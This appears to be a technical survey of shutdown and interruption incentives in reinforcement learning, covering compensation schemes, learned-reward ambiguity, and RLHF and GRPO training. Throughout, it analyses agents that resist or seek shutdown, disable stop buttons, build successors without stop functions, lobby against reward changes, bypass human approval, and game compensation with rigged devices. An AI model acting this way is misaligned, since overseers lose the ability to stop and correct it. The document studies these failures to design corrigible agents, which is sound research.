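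Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion*, prove that the critic can use the state and the policy's memory instead of the full history, because the policy uses the history only through that memory. They trained a drone to chase another by camera. A critic given only the state did about as well as theirs in an open arena, but slightly worse when a wall could hide the other drone, probably because the chasing drone's behaviour then depended more on its memory. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) proves, for linear models, that giving the critic the state removes errors that arise when the agent's memory merges different situations.

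### When the operator stops only the dangerous runs

The probability of an interruption often depends on something the agent can't observe. Suppose one observation can come from two states. With probability 0.8 the state is safe and continuing earns 10. With probability 0.2 it is dangerous and continuing earns −50. On average, continuing is worth

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−50) = −2.

The operator can tell the states apart and shuts the agent down only in the dangerous one. Every run that continues then earns 10, so the learner's estimate converges to 10. Letting the button fail occasionally doesn't help much. If it fails in one of every ten dangerous runs, those runs make up 2 of every 82 that continue, and the average is still about 8.5.

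Under partial observability, Q-learning's guarantee fails even when the values are stored in a table. The learner has only the observation, and the agent gets to continue mostly when the underlying state is safe, so the outcome of an action depends on whether the operator intervenes. More data or a larger model might correct an estimate distorted by visit frequencies, but would not correct this one.

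Bootstrapping at the shutdown makes this worse because the learner then values each stopped run at 8.5 too. Given a choice between the dangerous area and a safe job worth 5, it will enter the dangerous area. An agent that behaved as if nobody would ever interrupt it should take the job, because uninterrupted visits lose 2 on average. If the operator goes home, the learner will lose that amount per visit instead of gaining the 8.5 it expected.

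Importance weights can remove this bias. Safe runs always continue, so they get a weight of 1. Dangerous runs continue one time in ten, so they get a weight of 10. Out of 100 visits, 80 safe runs and 2 dangerous ones continue, and the weighted average is

(80 × 10 + 2 × 10 × (−50)) / (80 + 20) = −2.

The table shows how the estimate depends on the true probability if the designer always uses a weight of 10.

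| Dangerous runs that really get through | Estimated value of continuing |
|---|---|
| 5% | 3.3 |
| 10% | −2 |
| 20% | −10 |

The weights must differ between dangerous and safe runs. If the designer knows only that 82% of all runs continue, every run gets the same weight and the estimate stays at 8.5.

The designer can get the right weights from Orseau and Armstrong's cap θ, because it is a setting in the agent's software. If θ is 0.9, the software ignores one press in ten at random. The designer can log every press and give a weight of 10 to each run that continued despite a press, without knowing what the operator saw. This doesn't work if the operator, instead of the software, decides which runs continue. An operator who lets only mild cases continue, worth −10 instead of −50, would raise the estimate to 6.

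The method still depends on some dangerous runs going uninterrupted. With θ at 0.9, there is a 13% chance that none does in the first 100 visits, which leaves the estimate at 10. As θ approaches 1, the weights grow without limit and the gaps between uninterrupted dangerous runs get longer.

### A stop as evidence

In this example, a stop proves there is danger, and the right payment depends on whether the designer takes that into account. The table shows how much entering this place is worth to the agent under different payments, assuming the button now always works.

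| Payment for each stop | Where the figure comes from | Worth of entering |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | average of the runs that continue | 10 |
| 0 | no compensation | 8 |
| −2 | value of continuing before the stop | 7.6 |
| −50 | value of continuing, given the stop | −2 |

Only the last payment makes entering worth the same as it would be without an operator. The value of continuing "given what the agent knows" must therefore take into account that the agent has just been interrupted. This made no difference in the two-door example because the interruption was independent of the prize's location. A critic that is given both the history and the state produces the right value in both examples, because it bases the value for each run on what would have happened in that run.

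But an added reward of −50 penalizes the agent for being rescued by as much as the loss the rescue prevented, so the agent becomes indifferent between having a working off switch and suffering the disaster. With no added reward, disabling the switch would reduce the value of entering from 8 to −2, so the agent has a good reason to leave the switch alone. The drawback is that it will enter more readily because it relies on the operator.

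Making the agent disbelieve in interruptions has a different effect. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's version of effective disbelief, the agent discards the histories in which a given event happens and rescales the probabilities of the rest. If the event is the interruption, only the safe state remains, so the agent values entering at 10 and acts as if interruptions were impossible because there could be no danger.

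An agent that learns nothing from a stop can also repeat its mistake. Suppose the operator halts the agent, then hands back control and leaves it a choice between continuing and taking a detour worth −20. If the agent ignores the stop, it still values continuing at −2 and goes ahead, but if it treats the stop as evidence, it values continuing at −50 and takes the detour. An agent can use this evidence without treating the lost reward as a reason to avoid the operator, but a learning rule that deletes interruptions discards both the evidence and the lost reward.

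How much an agent should defer depends on who knows more. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies an AI and a human who share a goal but have different information. The AI can act at once, shut itself down or wait for the human to allow or stop the action. The paper proves that the AI can always wait without loss if the human knows everything the AI knows, and that it never needs to wait if it knows everything the human knows.

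When the human and the AI each have private information, the AI may do best to bypass the human, even if the human is perfectly rational. In one example, the AI has code that will delete some files. The human knows which of two versions of the operating system is running, and the AI knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

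| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always waits, the human's best policy is to stop the code on version 1.0 and allow it on version 2.0, which earns 1 on average. The best pair of policies earns 1.75 on average. The AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only with modern code, so when it waits, the human also learns that the code is modern.

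Giving the human more information can make the AI wait less. In a variant with three versions, the AI always waits if the human can see only the first digit of the version number. If the human can see the full number, the AI runs one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Garber and colleagues find that giving the AI less information, or letting it send more messages, can also make it wait less. These effects can occur even if the human infers nothing from the AI's choice to wait. A human who ignores that choice can do worse with better information, which could give the AI a reason to withhold it. The model covers a single decision with free human feedback, and Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice.

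Garber and colleagues don't consider compensating the AI for being stopped, but we can calculate its effect from their payoffs. Running legacy code at once is worth (3 − 1)/2 = 1 to the AI. Waiting is worth −0.5, because the human stops the code exactly when it would have earned 3. Compensating the AI with 1, the code's expected value before the AI knew the human's decision, raises the value of waiting only to 0. Compensating it with 3 raises that value to 1, which makes the AI indifferent between waiting and running the code at once.

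With modern code, the same rule charges the AI 5 for each stop. This lowers the value of waiting from 2.5 to 0, the same as running the code at once, so exact compensation also removes the AI's reason to ask before it crashes the computer. If a designer kept the payment of 3 but dropped the charge of 5, the AI would prefer to wait with modern code and lose nothing by waiting with legacy code. If it waits in both cases, the human keeps full control, but the human's average result falls from 1.75 to 1.

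## Rewards that are learned rather than specified

The earlier sections assumed that a designer wrote the reward function. For many tasks nobody can write one, so designers fit a reward function to data about what people do or prefer, and the agent maximises the fitted function. Bahrpeyma distinguishes this from shaping because a learned reward replaces the task reward instead of adding to it. The shaping theorem therefore cannot guarantee that a learned reward is right, but it describes one kind of error that may be undetectable from the data.

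### Demonstrations and comparisons

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations. It assumes a rule connecting a demonstrator's reward to their behaviour, then looks for a reward that would produce the behaviour in the data. The simplest rule is that demonstrators always act optimally. Another rule, Boltzmann rationality, allows for mistakes. Demonstrators choose action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(βA*(s, a)), so worse mistakes are rarer, and β determines how much rarer.

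The other common method uses comparisons. People look at two stretches of behaviour and pick the better one. If the stretches have returns G₁ and G₂, the usual model gives the second a probability of

exp(βG₂) / [exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)]

of being picked. At β = 1, people pick the better stretch 73% of the time if the returns differ by 1, and 88% of the time if they differ by 2. Training adjusts the learned reward until it predicts people's choices as well as possible.

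### What unlimited data would settle

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out how much of the reward each kind of data determines, given unlimited data and a correct assumed rule linking the data to the reward. Their answer involves shaping, scaling and *S′-redistribution*, which changes the rewards for the different next states an action can lead to while keeping their average the same.

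| Data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| A policy that uses every optimal action | any change that leaves the same actions optimal |
| A Boltzmann-rational policy | shaping and S′-redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | shaping with the same potential in every starting state |
| Preferences between gambles over whole trajectories | the same, and the scale |
| Exact returns of whole trajectories | shaping with a potential of zero in every starting state |
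| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | at least the scale, and in some tasks much more |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | nothing |

Every row also leaves open the rewards for transitions that cannot happen in the training task.

Noisy comparisons reveal more about the reward than noiseless ones because the frequency of mistakes shows how far apart two returns are, while a noiseless choice shows only which is higher. Trajectory fragments reveal more than whole trajectories because they can stop anywhere. For example, comparing a single step with an empty fragment shows whether that step's reward is positive.

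This depends on the fragments having different lengths. If every fragment lasts ten steps, adding 1 to the reward for each step raises all the returns equally, so the change can't be detected by comparing fragments. Skalse and colleagues leave the effect of such length limits to future work.

Most of this ambiguity is harmless for an agent that stays in its training task. Skalse and Abate (2023) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by some combination of shaping, positive scaling and S′-redistribution. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator therefore reveals enough to rank every policy correctly, but that ranking is for a task without interruptions.

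### A hidden potential at shutdown

The following derivation combines these results with the compensation derived earlier. Suppose the learned reward equals the true reward plus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), for some potential Φ that nobody chose or knows about. All values then shift by −Φ, so the learned value of a state is V*(s) − Φ(s). If somebody shuts the agent down in s_N after N steps and pays it C, its total learned reward is

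true return + γ^N [Φ(s_N) + C] − Φ(s₀).

If the designer computes C from the same learned reward, C is V*(s_N) − Φ(s_N). The hidden potential cancels, and the bracket becomes V*(s_N), which is the correct compensation. With a fixed shutdown reward c, the bracket is Φ(s_N) + c, so the potential does not cancel. Setting c to zero then has the same effect as giving a true reward of Φ(s_N) at shutdown.

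As an example, suppose an endless task has γ = 0.9 and a state where the true value of continuing is 5. A constant potential of −10 adds 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 to the reward at every step, and a constant potential of +10 subtracts 1.

| Hidden potential | Added per step | Learned value of continuing | Effect of a zero-reward shutdown | Payment from learned values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | +1 | 15 | agent avoids it | 15 |
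| 0 | 0 | 5 | agent avoids it | 5 |
| +10 | −1 | −5 | agent seeks it | −5 |

All three rewards produce the same behaviour as long as nobody interrupts, so a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator cannot help the designer choose between them. But one agent would give up almost 15 units of reward to prevent a shutdown, and another would give up almost 5 to cause one. The reward adjustments in the last column make each agent indifferent to shutdown. For the third agent, the adjustment is a penalty of 5 when it is shut down.

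An error in the scale of the learned reward has a similar effect. If the learned reward is half the true one, the agent values the state at 2.5. A fixed compensatory reward of 5, which is correct for the true reward, would then make the agent seek shutdown. Compensation computed from the learned reward would also be halved, to 2.5, and so would still match the agent's value for the state.

Overrides are less sensitive to a hidden potential Φ in the learned reward. The compensating reward for a forced action f is V*(s) − Q*(s, f), and the potential shifts both terms by −Φ(s), so the difference is correct whatever the potential is.

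### Interruption as a change of task

Learned rewards can fail badly when the transition probabilities change. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, and the true reward is 2 in both cases. S′-redistribution allows learned rewards of 102 for the first state and −98 for the second, which fit the data equally well because they also average 2. If the probability of the first state rises to 60%, the learned reward for the action averages 0.6 × 102 − 0.4 × 98 = 22, although the true reward is still 2.

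In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that after any change in the transition probabilities, however small, the data still fit rewards that are as far apart as the paper's distance measure allows.

Interruptions also change the transition probabilities, but exact compensation turns the Bellman equation of the interrupted task back into that of the training task, where the learned reward ranks actions correctly. The code must apply the reward model to the state the agent reached before the interruption, not to the transition to the switched-off state. If that transition never occurred in training, the data do not constrain the reward the model gives it.

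The discount factor has to stay the same as well. If a potential entered the reward at γ = 0.9 and the agent later plans with γ = 0.99, the terms no longer cancel. Each later visit to a state s then costs the agent 0.99 × Φ(s) − 0.9 × Φ(s) = 0.09Φ(s), discounted to the step on which it arrives, plus a correction for the discount. More exactly, the sum over a trajectory is

−Φ(s₀) − 0.09 [Φ(s₁) + 0.99 Φ(s₂) + 0.99² Φ(s₃) + …],

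so the agent avoids states with a high hidden potential even when nobody interrupts it.

### Imitation learners that loop or quit

In practice, learned rewards have biased agents both towards and against ending an episode. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) studied adversarial imitation learning, in which a classifier learns to distinguish an expert's steps from the agent's. Its output D is the estimated probability that a step is the expert's, and the agent's reward rises with D. One common reward formula, −log(1 − D), is never negative, while another, log D, is never positive. The code usually gives zero reward after the episode ends, so the choice of formula alone can determine whether the agent gains by continuing.

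In their example, an expert goes from s₁ to s₂ and then to a goal. With the always-positive formula, a fully trained classifier gives a reward of about 0.30 for the first step, 0.48 for the second and almost nothing for a step back from s₂ to s₁. At γ = 0.99, copying the expert yields a return of 0.77, while going back once and repeating the first step before finishing yields 1.06. The agent therefore does better by looping than by going straight to the goal. With these rewards, a single loop lowers the return only when γ is below about 0.73.

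The bias can also be mistaken for successful imitation. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, an episode ends when the robot falls. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the trained classifier with one that always output 0.5, which gave the agent the same positive reward at every step and no information about the expert. The agent still reached about a third of the expert's score, more than an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. But when a robot arm had to reach a block as quickly as possible, the always-positive reward failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations.

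A third formula, log D − log(1 − D), can give positive or negative rewards. Early in training, however, the classifier easily distinguishes the agent's unskilled steps from the expert's, so most rewards are negative. Agents then often learn to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

Their remedy is to also learn a reward for the state after an episode ends. The code adds a "finished" marker to the state description, and the classifier learns from the expert's data how desirable the finished state is. This removes the effect of a constant shift in the rewards. If every reward, including the one for being finished, is 1 too high and γ = 0.9, the values of continuing forever and of having finished both rise by 10, so the difference between them stays correct.

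The same remedy could mislead an agent about shutdowns. It sets every other part of the finished state's description to zero, so success and an operator's shutdown lead to identical finished states. If all the expert's episodes ended in success, the agent would receive the reward for success whenever somebody switched it off. The code should therefore use the finished state and its learned reward only when the task really ends, and treat a shutdown as a truncation.

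### Paying for the exploit

A learned reward can also be wrong in ways that change the best behaviour. People don't follow the assumed rules exactly, and Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that the Boltzmann model guarantees a correct ranking of policies only if its only error is in the value of β. The learned reward can also be wrong about behaviour that a finite dataset barely covers.

Suppose a cleaning robot's learned reward gives 2 per step for ordinary cleaning and 3 per step for tipping dust out and collecting it again, which nobody wants. At γ = 0.9, these are worth 20 and 30 if continued indefinitely. An operator stops the robot after one step of tipping. The robot could also tip dust where nobody can see it, which earns 2.5 per step because it has to move around more.

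| Behaviour | Worth without compensation | Worth with full compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Clean honestly | 20 | 20 |
| Tip dust openly, stopped after one step | 3 | 30 |
| Tip dust out of sight | 25 | 25 |

With full compensation, the robot earns 3 and then receives 30, discounted to 27. This is everything the exploit would have earned, so being stopped gives the robot no reason to change. A learning rule that ignores interruptions has the same result, as in the earlier experiment where agents kept attempting an exploit that their supervisor aborted.

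Withholding compensation does not correct this robot's behaviour either, because it would then tip dust out of sight. Too little compensation has the same effect. If the operator gives a share w of the full amount, open tipping is worth 3 + 27w, which is less than the 25 from hidden tipping when w is below about 0.81. Full compensation at least keeps the fault where people can find it.

Compensation can be defended on the grounds that people should use a stop to correct the reward model, not to change the agent's estimate of how much reward it loses by being stopped. They can add the stopped run to the comparison data and mark it as worse than honest cleaning. If the retrained model gives 0 for tipping dust, honest cleaning becomes the best choice whether or not anybody is watching. This works only if the model generalises from the open exploit to the hidden one, which people may never have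 seen.

The labels should cover only what happened before the stop. If people rate recordings that include the shutdown itself, the reward model may learn that being switched off is bad, which would give the agent a reason to avoid shutdown. Until the retraining takes effect, the robot will repeat the exploit whenever it can, so this approach is suitable only where people can catch the exploit every time and each attempt does little harm.

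### Old values after retraining

Retraining changes the reward at once, but the value estimates used to set the extra reward for being stopped take longer to catch up. Suppose the new model gives 0 for tipping dust, while the estimate for a robot stopped in the act is still 30. Tipping dust once now earns 0 + 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 for cleaning properly, so the robot will keep tipping dust to get the extra reward.

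The correct compensatory reward is now 20, because a robot that carried on could go back to cleaning without tipping. If each update replaces the old estimate V with 2 + 0.9V, the initial error of 10 shrinks by a tenth each time. Open tipping stays more attractive than cleaning until the fifteenth update, and those updates may never happen if the operator always stops the robot.

A compensatory reward computed from an old reward model can be wrong after the model is replaced, even if neither model is wrong. Suppose the old model includes a constant potential of −10 and the new one includes +10. Both lead to the same behaviour when the agent isn't interrupted, but a state worth 5 has a value of 15 under the old model and −5 under the new one. An agent that receives the old compensatory reward therefore gets 20 too much.

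Skalse and Abate's 2024 paper contains a way to remove such differences. It replaces the learned reward for taking action a in state s with the average, over the possible next states, of

R(s, a, s′) − V^π(s) + γV^π(s′),

where V^π is the value of some fixed policy π under R. Any two rewards that differ only by shaping and S′-redistribution become identical. This is shaping with V^π as the potential, so π itself has a value of zero everywhere afterwards. If π is the agent's own policy, zero is then the right payment for a shutdown. But the designer has to estimate V^π again for each new reward model, and this is the same estimate that retraining has made stale.

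Kostrikov and colleagues recompute the rewards for stored steps with the latest classifier each time they reuse those steps. This keeps the rewards up to date, but the value network that learns from them still lags behind. A cautious designer would therefore recompute the values in full before compensating the agent under a new reward model. If the agent can foresee the retraining, it may also need compensation for the switch from one reward to another, or it will have a reason to prevent the retraining.

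### Shaping in language-model training

Language models are the most widely used systems trained on learned rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare responses to the same prompt, and a reward model R learns to predict their choices. The language model then maximises

E[ R(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

as *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) writes it. Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and the KL term measures how far the model π has moved from a reference version of itself. (This β is the weight of that penalty.) Shaping with a final potential of zero does not change the best policy here, because the KL term depends only on the policy and shaping still adds a constant for each prompt.

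Comparisons between responses to the same prompt cannot determine a constant added to all of their rewards. Adding 5 to the reward for every response to one prompt changes no prediction about which response is preferred, and it does not change the ranking of finished responses. The constant does matter if the code gives zero reward to a response that somebody cuts off. Being cut off is then the worst outcome if good and bad responses score 6 and 5, but the best if they score −4 and −5.

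A reward model's training data may also contain no unfinished responses. In *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used 103,000 pairs of reasoning traces, all leading to a correct answer, to train a model that scores reasoning quality. Those pairs provide no direct evidence of how the model should score a trace that an operator stopped halfway.

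Several papers from 2026 use potentials to reward language-model agents for progress on long tasks. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) and *Length Value Model* (2026) both point out that the theorem's usual conditions still apply. The latter builds a potential from predictions of response length. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) adds that the theorem guarantees the best policy stays the same but guarantees nothing about how fast the agent learns.

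Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular training method, makes the zero rule hard to follow. It samples several attempts at the same task, subtracts their average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If every attempt fails and earns zero, the model learns nothing from the group. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Tev* that a model with a 5% chance of success learns nothing from 66% of its groups of eight. Shaping that follows the zero rule would not help if the code adds up each attempt's rewards before comparing attempts, because all failed attempts would still have the same total. Cipollone and colleagues described this drawback.

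Hu and colleagues therefore keep the final potential and acknowledge that this changes the objective. An attempt earns 1 if it passes, plus 0.25 times a progress score between 0 and 1. Any attempt that passes earns 1.25, and no failed attempt earns more than 0.25. A policy that passes less often can still earn a higher average reward. For example, a policy that passes one time in ten and otherwise makes no progress averages 0.125, while one that never passes but always reaches a progress score of 0.6 averages 0.15.

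An agent that runs out of turns or text before submitting its work keeps only the progress reward. In one group of eight attempts, five ended this way, and another finished the work but never submitted it, so it earned 0.25 instead of 1.25. The potential the agent keeps is a boundary term, and here it makes up for only part of the loss. That may be sensible for a budget the agent should respect. If the code treated an operator's stop the same way, an agent about to submit finished work would lose 1 by being stopped.

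Other methods apply potential differences to individual steps or groups of steps, so they can provide a signal without keeping a final potential in the total. *PGPO* (2026) estimates potentials from groups of attempts that pass through the same state and uses the differences to assign credit within an attempt. *TACO* (2026) rewards a tool-using model for the change in its expected success. The paper presents the shaping theorem as an argument that this reward is sound, not as a guarantee for the whole training process, because GRPO rescales the rewards and the estimates of success are approximate.

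In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) gave language-model agents a reward, weighted at 0.1, for improving their predictions of the next observation. Because these rewards telescope, they could change an episode's total by at most 0.1, while success earned 10. Yet all eleven runs that kept this reward with the usual GRPO scaling collapsed. In a simulated household, the agents ended up predicting almost perfectly but almost never completed a task.

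The theorem did not apply, because the potential scored the agent's own predictions and so depended on its policy. But the damage came from dividing by the standard deviation. When every attempt in a group fails, the small prediction rewards can be the main difference between them, and the division makes that difference as large as one between success and failure. Weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 all led to collapse. When Wang removed only the division, the agents did as well as those without the prediction rewards.

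Hu and colleagues use the same division, so their weight of 0.25 also cancels in groups where every attempt fails. Their progress score is harder to exploit because it compares the agent's files with a known correct solution. They tested 14 ways of cheating, and all scored zero.

Dividing by the standard deviation would also magnify errors in compensation. Suppose four attempts are all worth 1, but an operator stops one of them and the compensation brings its reward to 1.01. The average is 1.0025 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so the stopped attempt gets an advantage of 1.5, the highest possible in a group of four. An error of 0.1 instead of 0.01 would give the same advantage. Without the division, the advantages would be 0.075 and 0.0075 respectively, and nearly correct compensation would leave the agent nearly indifferent to being stopped.

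## What a compensated agent may still do

If the designer compensates the agent with exactly V* at each shutdown and exactly the lost advantage at each override, the agent chooses in every state as it would in the uninterrupted task. Compensation can achieve no more than that. A perfectly compensated agent will therefore still do anything harmful that an agent nobody could interrupt would do, and the fault in that case lies in indifference as a goal. If only the compensated agent would do the harmful thing, the compensation must have departed from V*, and the fault lies in how the designer applied the shaping correspondence.

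Soares and colleagues ask for more than indifference. They want an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, has no incentive to prevent or cause a press, builds other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise pursues its normal objective.

### Stop buttons and successors

In one of their examples, an agent writes the software for heavy machinery on a building site. With a little extra work, it could make the machinery halt whenever somebody presses the agent's shutdown button. Suppose skipping this work raises the project's value from 10 to 10.01, but machinery left running after a shutdown does damage worth 1,000. The correction at shutdown adds the value of carrying on and subtracts the value of being shut down.

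| Software | Value of carrying on | Value of shutdown | Correction | Shutdown with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a stop function | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Without one | 10.01 | −1,000 | 1,010.01 | 10.01 |

The damage raises the correction by the same amount, so the agent loses nothing. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent leaves out the stop function however small the gain and however great the damage. An uninterruptible agent would leave it out too, so a more accurate correction would not help. If the designer stopped subtracting the value of shutdown, the damage would count against the agent, but an agent with unstoppable machinery would then have a strong reason to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed.

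The agent's own stop button has the same problem. An indifferent agent gains nothing by mending a loose wire in the button, and will strip it for parts if the parts are useful. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) simulated this in the car factory with compensation in place. At one step, the agent could press its button or disable it. It did one or the other when that raised the step's production by 1%, and left the button alone when that lowered production by 1%.

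Holtman therefore proposes making interference difficult. The operators regularly send the agent a cryptographically signed permission to continue, and the agent treats a missing permission as a press of the stop button. It would have to break the encryption or attack the operators' centre to disable the button. The design also reduces the need for upkeep, because a broken link stops the agent instead of leaving it unstoppable.

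Another reply gives up compensation. *Causal indifference*, which Carey and Everitt analyse, chooses the policy that maximises

E[ R_N | do(continue) ] + E[ R_S | do(shut down) ],

where R_N is the normal reward and R_S rewards proper shutdown. The "do" means that the calculation sets the instruction from outside, so the agent gets no credit for influencing it. In the example, software without a stop function scores 10.01 − 1,000 = −989.99 and software with one scores 10, so the agent includes it.

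Because the fixed weights replace the real probability of a press, this agent would spend almost 1,000 on the stop function even if the chance of a press were one in a million. Soares and colleagues leave open how much an agent should spend on preserving its shutdown behaviour, and warn that preserving it "at all costs" could mean checking and rechecking it forever.

### Stops that call for preparation

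An indifferent agent won't prepare for a stop, as Orseau and Armstrong's example of a robot that people halt every night at two o'clock shows. Suppose the robot loses 1 unit of reward by securing its work beforehand, and leaving the work unsecured causes 20 units of damage overnight. Exact compensation gives the robot what it would have earned by working through the night, in which case no damage would have occurred. Securing the work therefore only reduces its reward by 1.

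If the schedule is known, the designer can make the nightly stop part of the task and include the time of day in the state. The robot then loses reward for any damage the stop causes, so it has a reason to secure its work. But it also loses the reward for the night's work, say 5, so it has a reason to resist the stop. Giving it a reward of 5 for the lost hours and nothing for the damage makes a robot that has secured its work indifferent to the stop. A robot that would lose less than 1 by blocking the stop would still block it instead of securing its work.

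Holtman calls the general problem bureaucratic blindness and compares it to a government agency that keeps granting subsidies under an old policy until the day the new one takes effect. In a simulation from 2020, the factory agent could interrupt production to build extra capacity for petrol cars. It did so on the step before people switched its reward to electric cars, and never used the new capacity. In another run, the machines for electric cars would fail at step 10 unless the agent serviced them at step 3. The agent without a balancing term serviced them, but the agent with one let them fail.

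The repair is a penalty of 10,000 in any state from which an agent building electric cars could no longer earn at least 5. The compensated agent did the maintenance once this penalty was added. The penalty gives the agent no reason to lobby, because it applies equally in the hypothetical future used for the balancing term, where the change never comes. It also helped with successors. In the 2019 simulations, the agent could build a second petrol-car line run by another agent, with or without a stop function at the same price. It was indifferent between the two with compensation alone, but chose the line that could be stopped when the penalty was added. However, the penalty has no effect on a line that makes only petrol engines, because the new reward function counts only finished cars, so the designer has to foresee which abilities and which successors will matter.

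Blindness to the change can even bring back lobbying. In a second factory world, if the agent keeps building petrol cars after people change its reward, they conclude that it is faulty and wreck its petrol-car machines. A compensated agent obeys the change, so it would never provoke this attack. But its compensation is based on the value it would get by ignoring the change, which now includes the effects of the attack. Delaying the change delays the imagined attack, so the agent lobbied at lobbying powers from 0.4 to 0.8, though not at lower or higher ones. Holtman had argued in 2019 that a compensated agent with the penalty could meet all five requirements of Soares and colleagues, given suitable physical safeguards. In the revised version of that paper, he acknowledges that an agent can meet them and still lobby.

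The compensation here is exactly V*, but for the wrong "uninterrupted task". In defining that task, the designer removed the change of reward but left in the people's reaction to being ignored.

### When to value the loss

Carey's button-state example also shows what people can lose when an agent bypasses the button for a small gain. A person supervises an agent that can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to the person. In 10% of cases, a sign error in the agent's reward function makes it value the bad outcome at +54 instead of −50. The faulty agent therefore always takes the risky action, and the person loses 50 in 5% of all games, an average loss of 2.5, which outweighs anything the person can win.

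If the risky path leads through a button state where the agent must obey a shutdown order, the person can ask for the safe action and shut down any agent that takes the risky path. This strategy earns 0.9 on average. With compensation based on the button state, it still works if bypassing that state slightly lowers the agent's reward, but if bypassing it slightly raises the reward, no strategy leaves the person better off.

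An uninterruptible agent would take the profitable detour too, so the detour is another limit of indifference. Carey's alternative, compensating the agent with the value of avoiding shutdown, makes the two routes equally valuable at the fork but gives the agent a reason to seek shutdown once it reaches the button state. If continuing from that state is worth 10 and shutdown gives a reward of 10.1, the agent would give up almost 0.1 to make somebody press the button. No single amount of compensation removes both motives, because the agent's loss from shutdown is different when measured from the fork than from the button state.

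Valuing the loss from a point before the press can cause another error. Holtman tested a correction calculated from the step before the press, which counted the agent's last action again. If that action built nine petrol cars, the old reward function scored them at +18 and the new one at −18, so the agent received the difference as a bonus of 36. A powerful agent lobbied for an earlier press to collect the bonus sooner. Unlike the detour, this incentive comes from the correction itself, and it disappears when the correction values both futures from the state in which the press occurs.

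### Influence over the payment

Soares and colleagues describe an agent that can raise its compensation without changing the code. It gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. It can also build a small arm that presses its shutdown button on tails. If the button is pressed, their correction gives the agent the average value of the futures in which it isn't pressed. With the arm in place, all of those futures have heads, so the agent gets 10 even when it is shut down. Building the arm is therefore worth 10. They compare this to "managing the news", a criticism philosophers have made of evidential decision theory.

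Compensation based on the actual state doesn't have this flaw. Once the coin has landed on tails, V* is 0, so the agent receives 0 for a shutdown and gains nothing from the arm. Holtman's simulations showed the difference with the factory agent, which could gamble a step's production of ten cars on winning twenty or none, with an arm that pressed the button after a loss. The agent gambled even with a 30% chance of winning under the correction of Soares and colleagues, but only with a chance of at least 50% under Holtman's. It still built the arm when it gambled, because the arm was free, and Holtman again suggests making such devices expensive. A critic trained only on runs that continue would bring the flaw back, because its estimate also averages over futures without a press.

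The subtracted term in the balancing formula creates another loophole, which Holtman found while trying to prove that the correction worked. In the endless factory, the correction is 200 − 100 = 100, the value of petrol cars under the old reward function minus the value of electric cars under the new one. The second value is calculated for an agent that has only the new reward function, but the real agent keeps a combined function containing both. It can therefore build a device that reads the function in its processor and halts electric-car production if it finds only the new one.

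The device never operates in reality, but it lowers the imagined value from 100 to 0. The agent then receives 200 for the change and still earns 100 from electric cars, for a total of 300 instead of 200. In simulations, the agent built such a device and lobbied for an earlier press. Holtman fixes this by computing both values with the combined function in place, so that no device can distinguish the imagined agent from the real one.

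Simpler tricks would work on a learned estimate. Suppose a delivery robot's value estimate rises by 1 for each parcel on board, and loading an empty box reduces its reward by 0.1. If the chance of shutdown is above 10%, loading empty boxes increases the robot's expected return, and each box gives it another reason to get itself shut down. An uninterruptible robot would never load them. Assuming exact compensation therefore means assuming that the estimate stays exact in every state the agent can bring about, including states it would enter only to inflate the estimate.

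### Deleting the payment

The correspondence with shaping also takes for granted that the agent cannot edit its rewards. Since an agent would lose nothing by deleting the corrective reward C for a switch from R to R′, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest subtracting slightly less:

C = V*(R, h) − (1 − ε) V(R′, π, h).

The agent's expected total then gains an extra term, ε times the value under R′. Armstrong and O'Rourke expect this to make C more stable and probably not to change the agent's behaviour. They don't test the adjustment, but it could be tested on their concert robot.

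At the door, the robot loses 1/300 per person if it judges by looks and 1/200 if it gives everyone a wristband. At the bar, it earns 0.5 per person under the first policy and 0.995 under the second. Giving everyone a wristband becomes the better policy when 0.495ε exceeds 1/600, so ε must stay below about 0.0034 to prevent this. A designer who set ε to 1%, thinking that was small enough to be safe, would get the original problem back.

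Even a small enough ε doesn't protect C. If the robot deletes C just before the bar opens, it will serve drinks exactly as it would have anyway, so by its present goal it loses nothing at any ε. If it counts the reward it will actually receive, deleting C increases that reward, because C subtracts 1 − ε for each person with a wristband. The adjustment instead protects the robot's later pursuit of R′, since the robot now loses a little if it sabotages that pursuit.

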